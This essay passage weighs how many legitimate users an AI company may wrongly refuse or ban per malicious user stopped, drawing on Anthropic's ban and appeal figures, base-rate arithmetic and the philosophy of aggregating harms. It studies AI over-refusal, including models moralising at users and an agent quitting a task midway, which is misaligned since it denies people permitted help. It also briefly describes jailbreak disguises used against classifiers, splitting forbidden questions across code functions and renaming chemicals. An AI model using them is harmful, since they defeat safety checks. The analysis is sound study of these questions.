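Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, but malicious users probably did not become eight times as common in six months. Claude may have had more users, and Anthropic may have become better at finding violations or stricter about them. Anthropic does not give the total number of accounts or the reasons for the bans, so outsiders can't tell how much each factor contributed.

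The child-safety figures in the same reports show that such counts can easily change for reasons other than users' behaviour. Anthropic reported 613 pieces of content to the American clearing house for child abuse material in the first half of 2025 and 5,005 in the second half, then made 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026. Over that time, it added classifiers that detect previously unknown images, where its system had only recognised known ones, and switched from counting pieces of content to counting reports.

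Many bans have nothing to do with malice as defined here. For the first two periods in the table, Anthropic mentioned only breaches of its Usage Policy, which sets out what people may use Claude for. Since then it has also listed breaches of its terms of service and of its rules about which regions it serves. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (October 2026) reported that users said Anthropic had blocked them after they verified their identity with Russian documents. If they are right about the reason, Anthropic banned them because of where they came from, and the bans are not evidence of what they meant to do with the answers.

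The table also counts accounts rather than people, so one scammer with 200 accounts could appear in it 200 times. Anthropic warned investors that some users it removes could return through replacement accounts. The table omits malicious users whom Anthropic never noticed.

The same filing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026), estimates that customers who broke Anthropic's rules accounted for 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. This is a share of revenue, not users, and it again covers every kind of rule. A business that spent heavily from an unsupported country would add a lot to it, while somebody who used a free account to ask about nerve agents would add nothing. If 5% of users were malicious, even a mediocre classifier would refuse few legitimate users per malicious one, but the revenue figure doesn't show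 that 5% are.

### Overturned bans

If the number of bans doesn't show how many users are malicious, the number overturned might show how many are innocent. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026) that only 42,000 of 11.4 million bans were reversed on appeal. It took the low success rate of appeals as evidence that Anthropic bans people almost without regard to error, and summed up the policy as "better to kill ten thousand by mistake than let one slip away", the reverse of Blackstone's maxim.

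The figures don't support that. If nine out of ten appeals fail, it could be because reviewers hardly look at them, or because nine out of ten people who appeal did break the rules. 新智元 assumes that most people who appeal are developers and other heavy users who depend on Claude for their work. That may be true, but scammers who depend on Claude have the same reason to appeal.

About 96.5% of the banned accounts did not appeal. If all of those bans were correct and the reviewers made no mistakes, Anthropic wrongly banned 42,000 accounts. If the unappealed bans were wrong as often as the appealed ones, the number would be about 1.2 million. It could be higher still, because reviewers may have rejected good appeals, and a legitimate user may find it easier to switch to another chatbot than to appeal.

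A correct ban can also fall on a legitimate user, such as someone who meant no harm but used Claude from an unsupported country. That person would rightly lose an appeal, while a malicious user with a plausible story might win one, so an overturned ban is weak evidence about the user's intentions. But the jump in successful appeals in 2026, from about 3% to 11%, suggests that the large increase in bans brought more mistakes, though Anthropic may also have begun to review appeals more generously.

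### Other estimates of how common misuse is

OpenAI publishes cases of misuse rather than rates. It had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024, according to *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, 2025). A network may have a few accounts or many, and the total covers only those that investigators found and chose to write about.

The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT how to build biological weapons or make poisons since the summer of 2025. OpenAI suspended the accounts. Executives had reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, to avoid obstructing health researchers.

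Suppose 500 of a company's 500 million users asked a particular question about poison. To decide how to treat that question, the company needs to know what share of the people who ask it are malicious. The share of all users who ask it, one in a million, is the wrong base rate because most of the others never mention poison, so the company has no reason to consider refusing them. Some of the 500 were probably idly curious or morbid rather than murderous, but the share who meant harm could easily be one in ten or one in a hundred, which is thousands of times higher than the rate among all users.

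OpenAI found that people used its models to detect scams three times as often as to create them (SiliconANGLE, 2025), which is close to a base rate for one kind of request. If we group all of these requests together, a quarter are malicious, far more than in any of the examples with poisons and viruses. That would not justify refusing a pensioner who asks whether a text message is a scam. Scammers and the people trying to avoid them mostly ask for different things, so a system can tell them apart by their requests. The base rate of malicious users is probably close to zero among people who paste in a suspicious message, and much higher among people who ask for a fake investment adviser's life story.

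At the other extreme are requests that give almost no evidence of whether the sender is malicious. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that a "meaningful share of threat activity" consists of tasks such as translating texts, modifying code and creating websites. Because a vast number of other people also need translations, a company that refused to translate would turn away more legitimate users for each scammer it stopped than any plausible harm from the scams could justify.

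### Matching the rates

A company has to take its base rate and its false-flag rate from the same group. Suppose that 10,000 of the million requests are about biology or chemistry, and that these include all 100 malicious users and all 500 refusals. The classifier catches every malicious user, so it still refuses four legitimate users for each malicious one. The base rate among these scientific requests is 1%, a hundred times the rate in the traffic as a whole. But the classifier also refuses about 4% of the legitimate scientists, a hundred times the rate for legitimate users in general, so the two changes cancel out.

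If the company combined the 1% base rate for scientific requests with the tiny refusal rate for all traffic, it would conclude that it refused one legitimate user for every 25 malicious ones. It actually refuses 100 legitimate users for every 25 malicious ones. The mistake is easy to make because companies publish refusal rates for all traffic, most of which has nothing to do with weapons. Scientists are probably refused more often than the average user. Cunningham and colleagues noticed, for example, that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than a separate classifier did.

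Rates per request also differ from rates per person. The example of a million requests assumed one request per person, but somebody who uses a chatbot for work may send 1,000 a year. With a false-flag rate of 0.05% and random errors, that person has a 39% chance of at least one wrongful refusal in the year. In practice the errors will affect some people more than others, so a virologist may be wrongly refused every week while an accountant may never be.

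Malicious users also send many requests, which can make them easier to detect. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, OpenAI concluded that anyone building a biological weapon with its models would need weeks or months of sustained interaction, so it concentrated on detecting prolonged patterns of misuse instead of trying to block every potentially dangerous question.

Suppose every user sends 100 requests, and the classifier flags 1% of a legitimate user's requests and 90% of a malicious user's. If the company acts against anyone with at least ten flags, it will catch almost every malicious user. A legitimate user has less than one chance in a million of reaching ten flags by bad luck. With 100 malicious users in a million, the ratio of legitimate users refused to malicious users stopped would fall from 111 to one to nearly zero with the same classifier.

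Real systems can't do nearly so well, because the virologist's flags all have the same cause rather than coming from bad luck. She will reach ten in a few days. A malicious user can also spread his questions over several accounts, and if the company answers flagged requests while it waits for a pattern, he will already have some of his answers by the time it acts.

### Attackers who learn the rules

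The base rate for a kind of request also changes when the company starts to refuse it. Suppose 1,000 people a month ask a blunt question about making a toxin, and 100 of them are malicious. If the company refuses them all, it turns away nine legitimate users for each malicious one. After a while, 80 of the malicious users learn to hide the question inside a kind of programming task that 100,000 legitimate programmers also send.

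The blunt question now comes from 900 legitimate users and 20 malicious ones, so refusing it turns away 45 legitimate users for each malicious one. That ratio has risen even though the company's rule and the legitimate users are the same as before. To stop the 80 malicious users who switched to the programming task, the company would have to refuse 1,250 programmers for each attacker. If it considers one wrongful compliance 1,000 times as bad as one wrongful refusal, it should keep refusing the blunt question and answer the programming task, unless it can tell the disguised requests from the legitimate ones.

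Attackers do use such disguises. Some testers of Anthropic's older classifiers split a forbidden question across the functions of a computer program and asked the model to reassemble it. Others told the model to refer to dangerous chemicals as food flavourings. Anthropic's newer classifiers therefore read the request and the answer together.

Attackers who switch to disguising their questions may get worse answers. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of difficult science questions under two such disguises, and its score fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. A count of refusals leaves out this benefit because the company never refused those attackers.

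The attackers stopped asking the blunt question because the company refused to answer it, and some would come back if it began to answer. So neither the ratio of 45 to one nor a later month in which no attackers ask shows that the refusals have become pointless. To decide whether to lift a restriction, the company needs to know the base rate that would follow, which it can't get from its current traffic.

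### Why courts start from a better position

Police look for people connected with a crime, and prosecutors drop many of the cases they think they would lose. Defendants in criminal trials are therefore not a random sample of the population, and most of them may well be guilty.

Suppose that 800 out of 1,000 defendants are guilty, and that trials are as accurate as the classifier in the first example. The court convicts 720 of the 800 guilty defendants (90%) and two of the 200 innocent ones (1%). It therefore convicts one innocent person for every 360 guilty ones, while the chatbot refuses 111 legitimate users for every malicious one. The two ratios differ by a factor of about 40,000, entirely because guilty people are much more common among the defendants than malicious people are among the chatbot's users.

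If the police instead brought in a million residents at random, and 100 of them had committed a crime, the same trials would convict 111 innocent people for each guilty one. The California court imagined a similar case, in which 100,000 people are tested to find future killers. A court can set a high standard of proof and still convict most of the guilty because others have already gathered evidence against the people who appear before it. Judges tell jurors to presume the defendant innocent and not to treat the charge as evidence, but because of this filtering, the court still convicts fewer innocent people for each guilty one.

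No investigator has screened a chatbot's users for links to wrongdoing, and most of them have just come with a question. A company can partly imitate that screening by checking requests in stages, as Anthropic does. Its probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a stronger classifier. If 100 requests in a million were malicious and the probe sent all 100 to the classifier, about one in 550 of the requests reaching it would be malicious, instead of one in 10,000.

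That is a large improvement for a check that takes little compute, but it is still far from a courtroom in which four out of five defendants are guilty. The second classifier also reads the same conversation as the probe, whereas a detective can gather new evidence by visiting the suspect's house. OpenAI's investigators work more like police when they trace networks of accounts. They can do this for a few dozen networks, but a chatbot has to decide within seconds whether to answer each user.

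## How the severity of the harm changes the acceptable number

Two kinds of request can have the same base rate of malicious users and still call for different treatment, because one might help a petty thief and the other a mass murderer. The Victorian judge James Fitzjames Stephen objected to Blackstone's maxim on similar grounds. In a passage Volokh quotes, he likened it to giving soldiers bad guns because it is better to miss ten enemies than to hit one friend. "Everything depends on what the guilty men have been doing," he wrote, adding that something also depends on how the innocent man came under suspicion.

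A later British writer questioned the rule that it is better to let ten guilty men go free than to punish one innocent man, asking what use the number ten was if the ten went on to kill a hundred schoolchildren with a bomb. Following the rule would then lead to a hundred deaths, but only to some stolen wallets if the ten were pickpockets.

Courts have rarely varied the ratio by crime, although Volokh found that Virginia's number for housebreaking was somewhat below its usual ninety-nine. They have less need to vary it than an AI company does. Graver crimes usually carry heavier sentences, so convicting an innocent person and acquitting a guilty one become worse together, and the threshold depends only on the ratio between those two harms. But a student whom a chatbot wrongly refuses loses the same ten minutes whether the refusal was meant to prevent a stolen password or a nerve agent attack,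 so for refusals that ratio can differ by a factor of thousands between subjects.

### Putting a price on the harm

In the threshold formula, *H* is the harm of helping a malicious user and *C* is the harm of refusing a legitimate one. *H* is the product of two numbers:

*H* = size of the harm × rise in its probability that the model's help causes

The rise in probability measures uplift, the help a model gives beyond what the user could get elsewhere. If a would-be poisoner can find the same answer in a library book, or would almost certainly fail even with the answer, both the rise and *H* are close to zero.

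The table shows two invented cases. The limit in the last two rows is *H*/*C*, the largest number of legitimate users worth refusing for each malicious user at the threshold.

| | Fraud | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the harm | $10,000 | $1 trillion |
| Rise in probability | 2 percentage points | 1 in 100,000 |
| *H* | $200 | $10 million |
| Limit if a wrongful refusal costs $5 | 40 | 2 million |
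| Limit if a wrongful refusal costs $500 | 0.4 | 20,000 |

Ten minutes might be worth $5 to an ordinary user, and a lost day might be worth $500 to a professional. At $500, stopping one fraudster justifies refusing fewer than one legitimate user on average, so the system should refuse only when malicious users outnumber legitimate ones by at least five to two. For the catastrophe, it should still refuse up to 20,000 professionals to stop one attacker.

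Most types of request come from a mixture of people. If one legitimate user in ten is a professional who loses $500 and the others lose $5, the average loss is $54.50, of which the professionals account for $50. The limits are then about 3.7 for the fraud and 183,000 for the catastrophe. A company that estimated *C* from a typical user's $5 loss would set its limits about eleven times too high.

If everyone can find the answer elsewhere in a minute, the system should usually give it. Refusing would delay a legitimate user by only that minute, which lowers *C*, but it would do almost nothing to stop a plot that takes weeks.

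This way of measuring uplift has a weakness when several companies offer similar models. If five chatbots would all answer a dangerous question, each company can say that its own refusal would change nothing, and each will put *H* near zero. Yet the five chatbots together may have made the harm much more likely. To avoid this mistake, a company has to consider what would happen if its competitors followed the same rule.

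### Could a large enough harm justify refusing everyone?

The limit rises with the estimated harm, and the formula doesn't cap it. If the estimated harm of the catastrophe is $1 quadrillion instead of $1 trillion, the limit at $5 per refusal goes from 2 million to 2 billion. A chatbot with one malicious user among a billion would then have to refuse them all. Anyone could justify more refusals by imagining a worse disaster, much as the writers Bentham described won applause by naming a larger number.

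One reply is that if a tiny chance of causing a catastrophe counts, so does a tiny chance that a refused scientist would have helped to prevent one. Suppose that each wrongful refusal slows work on vaccines or defences, and so raises the chance of the $1 trillion catastrophe by one in ten billion. That adds $100 to the $5 cost of the refusal, and the limit falls from 2 million to about 95,000. There is still a case for refusing, but the limit no longer rises without end as the harm grows. If the catastrophe were a thousand times worse, the lost protection would also be worth a thousand times more, so the limit would rise only to about 100,000.

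The objection also holds only if answering the question makes the disaster more likely, which researchers can partly test. They can give one group of volunteers a model and another group only a search engine, set both a harmless task that resembles a step in making a weapon, and compare how many succeed. Answers to questions about photosynthesis or the history of the plague would give a poisoner no measurable help, so withholding them would deny legitimate users information without making a disaster of any size less likely.

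Such trials are too coarse to measure the smallest probabilities. If 12 of 100 volunteers succeed with the model and 10 of 100 without it, the estimated uplift is 2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 9 points either way. No trial could detect a rise of 1 in 100,000 in the chance of a catastrophe. An analyst has to estimate that figure by multiplying guesses at the probability that the user would go ahead, obtain the materials, succeed at each step and escape notice. If there are five guesses and each could be three times too high or too low, the product could be wrong by a factor of 243. Independent errors would partly cancel, but the product would still typically be wrong by a factor of about 12.

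Knowing these probabilities poorly doesn't justify ignoring them, because the true figure may be higher than the estimate as well as lower. Suppose an analyst thinks the rise is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10 million. The average is about 1 in 2,000, which is fifty times the figure in the table and would make the limit fifty times as high.

The company should be able to explain plausibly how a particular answer would help someone cause the disaster. It may be able to do so for instructions that make a virus spread more easily, and a very high limit on the number of legitimate users refused is then reasonable, even though the number is rough. If the only argument for refusing is that nobody can rule the disaster out, the same argument applies to almost every request, and also to almost every refusal.

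### Whether small costs add up

The calculations so far rest on the assumption that small losses add up. Government agencies often value a life at around $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At that value, the $10 million in the table equals one death, and under the formula, two million people losing ten minutes each, or 38 years in total, would be just as bad. Philosophers call this reasoning full aggregation, and many reject it.

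In *Comparing Harms* (1997), Norcross defends full aggregation with a chain of comparisons. Enough severe mutilations would be worse than one death, enough of some lesser injury would be worse than those mutilations, and so on through broken ankles and sprained ankles to mild headaches. If "worse than" is transitive, so that anything worse than the mutilations is also worse than the death, then enough mild headaches are worse than a death.

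Someone who rejects the conclusion has to either claim that one injury of some kind is worse than any number of slightly milder ones or give up transitivity. It is hard to say which injury the first claim would apply to. To illustrate the second option, Norcross imagines a trolley driver who gives up transitivity and has to choose between one death, a million broken legs and ten billion headaches. The driver thinks the death is better than the broken legs, the broken legs are better than the headaches, and the headaches are better than the death, so whichever the driver chooses, the driver will think another option is better.

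In *Great harms from small benefits grow*, Norcross (1998) reaches the same result by comparing risks. One death is less bad than five million people each running a one-in-a-million risk of death, since those risks would kill five people on average. Running such a risk is in turn less bad than having a moderate headache for a day, so one death is less bad than five million of those headaches.

Norcross also mentions speed limits. A higher limit can be worth having even if a few more people die and most drivers gain only convenience. Similarly, a company that raises its refusal threshold accepts that a few more malicious users will get help so that many other users lose less time. On full aggregation, delays to medical or security work need no special rule, because the company adds them to the rest with a larger *C*.

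In *Should the Numbers Count?*, Taurek doubted that numbers matter even when everyone stands to lose the same thing. *Taurek, numbers and probabilities* (Lawlor, 2006) describes his example, in which David needs all of a drug to survive, while five other people need only a fifth of it each. Taurek would toss a coin to decide who gets the drug, because each person stands to lose one life and nobody would suffer five deaths.

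Many philosophers who share John Taurek's concern for individuals would still save five people over one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one argument is that if flipping a coin is the right way to choose between one person and another, then flipping a coin between one person and five treats four of the five as if they weren't there. This argument lets numbers break a tie between equal losses, but it doesn't help compare a thousand inconvenienced programmers with one murder victim.

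If numbers never count, there is no limit on how many legitimate users a company could refuse for each malicious one it stops. It would compare only the worst loss on each side, so it would refuse any number of people to prevent one death, even if some of them lost a leg because of the delay. Taurek's own position may give even less guidance. Parfit (1978) argued in *Innumerate Ethics* that we should reject it because it implies we have no duty to relieve one stranger's agony rather than another's minor pain.

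### Jones and the World Cup

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon holds that an act is permissible only if it follows from a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. Each person's objection is considered separately, so a crowd can't win by adding its complaints together. *Philosophers and the World Cup* (Bertram, 2006) quotes his best-known example, in which a man called Jones has had an accident in a television station's transmitter room. Equipment has mashed his hand and is giving him extremely painful shocks. Rescuers can't free him without cutting off a World Cup match for fifteen minutes, and his injury won't get worse if they wait an hour for the match to end.

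Scanlon thinks they should free Jones at once, however many people are watching, because no viewer has anything comparable to lose. Bertram could imagine some Harvard philosophers freeing him, but doubted that the example drew on commonly held convictions.

In Scanlon's example, Jones is trapped in a television station's transmitter room, receiving painful electric shocks, and rescuing him means interrupting a football match that many people are watching. Scanlon argues that he should be rescued however many viewers there are. A legitimate user who loses ten minutes to a refusal is like one of the viewers, and a malicious user's victim is like Jones, so on Scanlon's reasoning no number of irritated users would justify helping the attacker. But if the transmitter also carried emergency calls, and cutting it off would leave several people without an ambulance, their complaints would be at least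 as serious as Jones's. Some refusals can do harm this serious, such as one that stops a hospital's security team from fixing a vulnerability while attackers are using it.

Limited aggregation adds up only claims that are serious enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side. *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (Voorhoeve, 2014) sets out a version of this view. On this view, saving a large number of people from being permanently bedridden can outweigh preventing one death, but sparing people a very minor harm cannot, however many people are involved.

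Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, argues that a harm counts against a stranger's death only if a person could permissibly spare himself that harm instead of saving the stranger. He may do so to avoid paraplegia but not a headache, so only paraplegia counts. Lazar, in *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, explains the idea through duties of rescue. If you would have had to give up a benefit to save someone, you can't complain when a third person gives up your benefit to save them.

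Voorhoeve reports a survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students and subscribers to a philosophy mailing list. Respondents said whether there was any number of headaches, or of cases of paraplegia, that one should prevent instead of saving a young adult's life.

| View that fits the answers | Enough headaches? | Enough cases of paraplegia? | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full aggregation | Yes | Yes | 4.1% |
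| Limited aggregation | No | Yes | 63.9% |
| No aggregation | No | No | 31.2% |

Only about one respondent in twenty-five gave the answers the dollar calculation requires, though Voorhoeve warns that the sample is unrepresentative, even of philosophers. This result doesn't show the calculation is wrong, but a company that relies on it should expect many people to disagree.

### Which refusals count

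Under limited aggregation, harms can add up to outweigh a death only if the people who suffer them would have no duty to bear them to save a stranger's life. A student would have a duty to go without help on an essay, so no number of refusals that each delay a student by ten minutes can outweigh a death. A doctor who needs to know quickly how two drugs interact has no such duty, because her patient may also die or suffer a permanent injury, so enough refusals like hers can outweigh a death.

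Suppose refusing one kind of toxicology question would certainly prevent one murder but would turn away 100,000 legitimate users. Most lose ten minutes, but ten are doctors whose patients suffer permanent injuries because of the delay. Someone who accepts limited aggregation ignores the lost minutes and compares ten injuries with one death. Someone who accepts full aggregation also counts the lost time, worth about $500,000, but this makes little difference beside the injuries. If the injuries are as serious as paraplegia, both may well decide that the system should answer.

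Without the doctors, the system should refuse under both views, since 100,000 is far below the limit of 2 million. The views differ only if the system would have to turn away more than 2 million people who each lose ten minutes. Under full aggregation it should then answer, while under limited aggregation it should still refuse, however many people there are. For most decisions, a company's choice of view therefore matters less than whether it knows how many of its refusals do serious harm, which a single refusal rate combining students and doctors doesn't show.

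Severity also affects the two views differently. Under full aggregation, a harm ten times as bad raises the acceptable number of refusals tenfold. Under limited aggregation, refused users' small losses may count against preventing a scam that would cost its victim $20, but they stop counting when the threat is a death.

That sudden change can produce odd results when a company makes one decision about several kinds of request. Suppose a death counts as 100 units of harm, a serious delay in treatment as 35, a broken arm as 10 and a lost weekend as 1. Suppose also that a lost weekend is serious enough to be weighed against a broken arm but not against a death.

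- Refusing programming questions would cost 20 people a weekend each and prevent one broken arm. The company should answer, because 20 is more than 10.
- Refusing medical questions would cause three serious delays and prevent one death. The company should again answer, because 105 is more than 100.
- If one cut-off covers both kinds of question, the lost weekends no longer count, because there is now a death on the other side. Refusing causes 105 units of harm that count and prevents 110, so the company should refuse both.

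*Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* discusses reversals of this kind, which the philosopher Joe Horton used to argue against limited aggregation. It concludes that they are unavoidable but not devastating. They are at least awkward for a company, because the right answer would depend on whether it had bought one classifier or two.

### Prospects beforehand and results afterwards

The victims in these examples will certainly die or suffer unless somebody helps them. A chatbot that helps a malicious user usually makes harm only slightly more likely, and often nobody can say who would be harmed.

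Suppose a pandemic would kill eight million of the world's eight billion people, and helping one malicious user raises its probability by 1 in 100,000. That adds 1 in 100 million to each person's risk of death. *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* (Francis, 2024) puts the risk of a fatal injury at about one for every ten million car trips in the United States, so the added risk is about a tenth of the risk from one trip. Helping the user would still cause 80 deaths on average.

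Philosophers disagree about whether to judge a refusal *ex ante*, by each person's prospects beforehand, or *ex post*, by what eventually happens to people. Judged *ex ante*, a professional who is certain to lose $500 if refused has a stronger complaint than anyone facing a one-in-100-million risk. The system would then have to answer her, and could hardly ever refuse anyone to protect a large population. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar problem, in which only one person can disarm a mine and doing so will certainly give him pneumonia. If he refuses, one of a hundred workers will suffer an injury ten times as bad. Each worker faces only a 1% risk, but it seems wrong for his certain pneumonia to settle the matter.

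A company can avoid this result by considering people's prospects when it chooses a policy, before anyone knows who will be refused or attacked. If everyone has the same chance of being refused and the same chance of being attacked, everyone has reason to want the policy with the lowest expected loss, which is roughly the one the formula recommends. Francis notes that even people who reject aggregation could accept a policy for this reason. But the chances are not equal. Someone who never uses a chatbot gains little from a permissive policy and still shares the risk of the pandemic, like the Amish farmer in the encyclopedia's example, who never flies but is killed by debris falling from a plane.

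Judging by results has the opposite problem, because it can rule out too much. Francis describes a vaccine that protects 100 million children from a serious disease and gives each a one-in-a-million risk of death. Vaccination is in every child's interest beforehand, but about 100 will die from it. If only results matter, and the disease never kills, those deaths seem to rule out the vaccine. The same reasoning would rule out almost any useful chatbot that will eventually help somebody commit a murder.

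Lazar observes that it is acceptable to take a tiny risk of killing someone by driving to the shops for popcorn, but if enough people take enough such risks, someone will die. Likewise, if a system helps 100,000 malicious users and helping each one adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of a pandemic, the chance of at least one pandemic is about 63%.

Francis proposes a compromise in which a small risk of death is serious enough to count even against another person's certain death, but not serious enough to stop minor losses from counting. On this view, the risks to eight billion people count in full as a reason to refuse the pandemic question, and the small losses of refused users also count in full. The company can add up both, as the dollar formula does. But when one person is almost certain to die, minor losses again don't count.

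Horton objects that it would be bizarre to save a known person rather than prevent any number of headaches, but let an unknown person die to prevent them. Francis answers with the example of seat-back screens on aircraft. If air pollution is proportional to economic activity, pollution from making these screens may kill between 100 and 330 people a year, but it is far from obvious that manufacturers should stop. The case for stopping would seem much stronger if making the screens leaked a chemical that was sure to kill several known people with a rare allergy. The example shows that people feel a difference between known and unknown victims, though they could be wrong to feel it.

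It can also be unclear who counts as a known victim. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer, 2021) discusses a dust cloud that will kill the one Californian with a certain genetic predisposition. Nobody knows who that person is, but their fate is already settled, and Steuwer argues that they can object as strongly as someone whose name is known. If a wheel picks the victim at random instead, nobody has such a strong objection beforehand.

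Francis's compromise also depends on how many malicious users the company considers at once. Helping one adds one in 100 million to each person's risk of death, but helping 100,000 adds about one in 1,000. Few people would call that trivial, and it might be large enough that a ten-minute delay no longer counts. Since the company chooses one threshold for all of these users, it should consider the total risk and all the refusals each legitimate user will face.

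A company chooses its threshold before it knows what a particular user will reveal. The encyclopedia gives two cases from the philosopher Frances Kamm. A city might let ambulances speed if this saves five patients for every pedestrian it kills, and many people would accept that policy. Far fewer would forbid an ambulance driver to brake for a pedestrian he can see, even if the delay would kill his five patients. A company can likewise accept that its threshold will let some malicious users through, but its system should still stop helping a user who names the person he means to kill.

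## Whether a refused user is wronged as a convicted innocent person is

The calculations so far have measured a wrongful refusal by what the user loses, usually a few minutes. Most people wouldn't measure a wrongful conviction that way. An innocent person who spends a year in prison loses a year, as does a patient who spends a year in hospital, but only the prisoner can complain that the state has wronged him. If refusing a legitimate user wrongs her in a similar way, a company that counts only her lost time has set *C* too low.

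### Why convicting the innocent might be worse

Defenders of Blackstone's asymmetry rely on some or all of four claims. Punishment gravely harms the person who suffers it. The state inflicts that harm itself. Inflicting harm is worse than failing to prevent it. And a conviction condemns someone, which is unjust if he did nothing wrong.

People have seldom spelled these claims out. When Jeffrey Reiman and Ernest van den Haag argued for and against the maxim in 1990, they could find no systematic defence of it. Halvorsen (2004), in *Is it Better that Ten Guilty Persons Go Free*, accepts the maxim but finds it harder to explain why it is true. Not everyone shares the intuition, either. Duke Law's *Beyond Protecting the Innocent* describes research in which many people rated false convictions and false acquittals as equally important errors. Mock jurors who held that view, or who thought false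 acquittals were worse, were more likely to convict.

The gravity of punishment can't explain the high criminal standard of proof by itself. Civil courts take children from their parents on the balance of probabilities, the same standard they use for disputes about garden hedges (Ross, 2024, *The Philosophy of Legal Proof*). A false acquittal can also do grave harm. Picinali (2018), in *Can the reasonable doubt standard be justified?*, sets out a reply from retributivists, who believe that criminals deserve to suffer in proportion to their crimes. They argue that if punishments are proportionate, punishing an innocent person for a crime is at least as bad for him as being its victim. But if it is only about as bad, a wrongly acquitted robber who robs two more people does more harm than a wrongful conviction for robbery.

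Reiman and others appeal to a social contract, under which the state owes its citizens protection against false conviction. Picinali's dialogue includes the reply that citizens would also want protection from crime, since otherwise they would have little reason to set up a state. A narrower argument is that the prosecution has more power than the defendant, because it has the police and the state's money behind it. Richard Lippke, whom Ross quotes, adds that jurors may see defence lawyers as "little more than hired guns" who would say their clients were innocent whatever the truth. (Lippke also wants the further anguish of crime victims counted on the other side.) Ross finds the argument from power promising but doubts that a high standard of proof is the best protection, because juries may guard against abuse whatever the standard.

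Much therefore depends on whether inflicting harm is worse than allowing it. When a court acquits a robber who robs again, the robber does the harm, and the state has only failed to stop him. One reason to judge allowing harm less harshly is that people can usually avoid harming others with little effort, whereas protecting everyone from harm would take over their lives. Picinali's consequentialist, who judges choices by their results, thinks this reason is weak here. The police have already found the robber and the court has tried him, so stopping him would take the state little more effort. The state also can't excuse itself by saying that he chose to rob, because it has a duty to prevent robberies.

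Lee, in *Deontology, Political Morality, and the State*, makes a similar point with a variation on the novel *Sophie's Choice*. A prison guard tells Sophie that if she shoots another prisoner, he will free five children who may otherwise die in the camp. If the children are strangers, perhaps she must not shoot. That is harder to say if the children are her own, because she then fails in a duty whatever she does. The state also has duties to both defendants and future victims. Lee still denies that it must convict people on weaker evidence, because a conflict between two duties doesn't by itself show that the duty to protect is the stronger one.

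Ross thinks the best defence of a high standard of proof is that courts condemn people on behalf of the community when they convict them. If courts convicted on evidence too weak to convince the public, the law would be punishing people whom most citizens weren't willing to blame. Ross contrasts this with quarantine, where a government might reasonably confine people who have a 50% chance of carrying a deadly disease, because it is managing a risk and blames nobody.

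### What changes when a chatbot refuses

Most refusals are closer to quarantine than to conviction, and much milder than either. A student who gets no answer about nerve agents loses ten minutes. She doesn't get a criminal record, and she can ask another chatbot or her tutor. She was turned away by a private company, as people often are, so there is less reason to fear state abuse than there is with a conviction. That fear would return if a government told companies whom to refuse.

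The distinction between doing and allowing harm mostly counts against comparing a refused user to a convicted innocent person. The state does harm when it convicts the innocent and allows harm when it acquits the guilty. A company, by contrast, contributes to an attack when its system helps a malicious user, but only withholds help when its system refuses a legitimate one. Anyone who defends Blackstone by saying that doing harm is worse than allowing it should therefore think that wrongly helping a malicious user is worse than wrongly refusing a legitimate one when the consequences are equally bad.

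This reversal has limits because the malicious user still chooses to attack, which arguably makes the company less responsible. Picinali's consequentialist would answer that someone who expects another person's crime can't so easily disclaim responsibility for it. On this view, a company that answers 10,000 people knowing that about ten are malicious expects their attacks. But a rule that makes suppliers fully responsible for every foreseeable misuse would go too far. Lee cites an estimate that the repeal of America's federal speed limits in 1995 led to 12,545 deaths over the following decade, and thinks it absurd to conclude that the government killed those people.

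A refusal can also do harm, not just withhold help. If a coding agent stops halfway through moving a hospital's patient records, the hospital may be worse off than if it had never used the agent. The company that sold the service also owes more to the hospital than to a stranger.

### Refusals that accuse the user

Some refusals do condemn. For *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), Li, Wang and colleagues sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models. The prompts came from 14 categories, including violent crime, hate and self-harm. Another model classified the replies, after being checked against human judgements. In 77% of cases the model replied without doing what the prompt asked. The models gave the following reasons for these refusals.

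| Reason for refusing | Share of refusals |
|---|---|
| The request is harmful, illegal or otherwise wrong | 70% |
| No reason | 23% |
| The model's rules or training forbid it | 6% |
| The model is unable to do it | 1% |

Three older models mostly gave no reason for refusing, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its refusals. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of refusals, but those from early 2026 did so in at most 4%.

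Because all the prompts were harmful, moral criticism may often have been fitting, and the results don't show how models refuse requests that merely look suspicious. The 70% also includes replies that criticise only the act, so models probably accuse the person less often than that. But a legitimate user can send a harmful prompt too. One prompt was a question about where to stab someone to paralyse them. Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused, and urged the user to see a mental health professional if they were having thoughts of harming others. A thriller writer who sent the same prompt could get the same advice. Even for prompts about suicide or self-harm, around 40% of refusals presented the request as wrong, although the user may well have been the person in danger.

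Li and colleagues didn't test whether users felt accused. They cite earlier research in which users found brief denials more frustrating than replies that offered information or an alternative, so leaving out the reason for a refusal may not help.

An accusation needs much stronger evidence than a refusal does. A system with a refusal threshold of 0.1% may turn away groups in which 999 of every 1,000 people are legitimate. If it accuses them all of planning a crime, it will be wrong about 999 of every 1,000. It could refuse the same people without accusing any of them by explaining that it withholds this information from everyone because a few would misuse it.

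### When the company closes the account

An account ban is more like a penalty than a refusal is. The company imposes it for something the user has supposedly done, and it stops her from using the system even for harmless work. Anthropic's 11.4 million bans in the first half of 2026 were therefore individually more serious than refusals, and a company should want more evidence for them.

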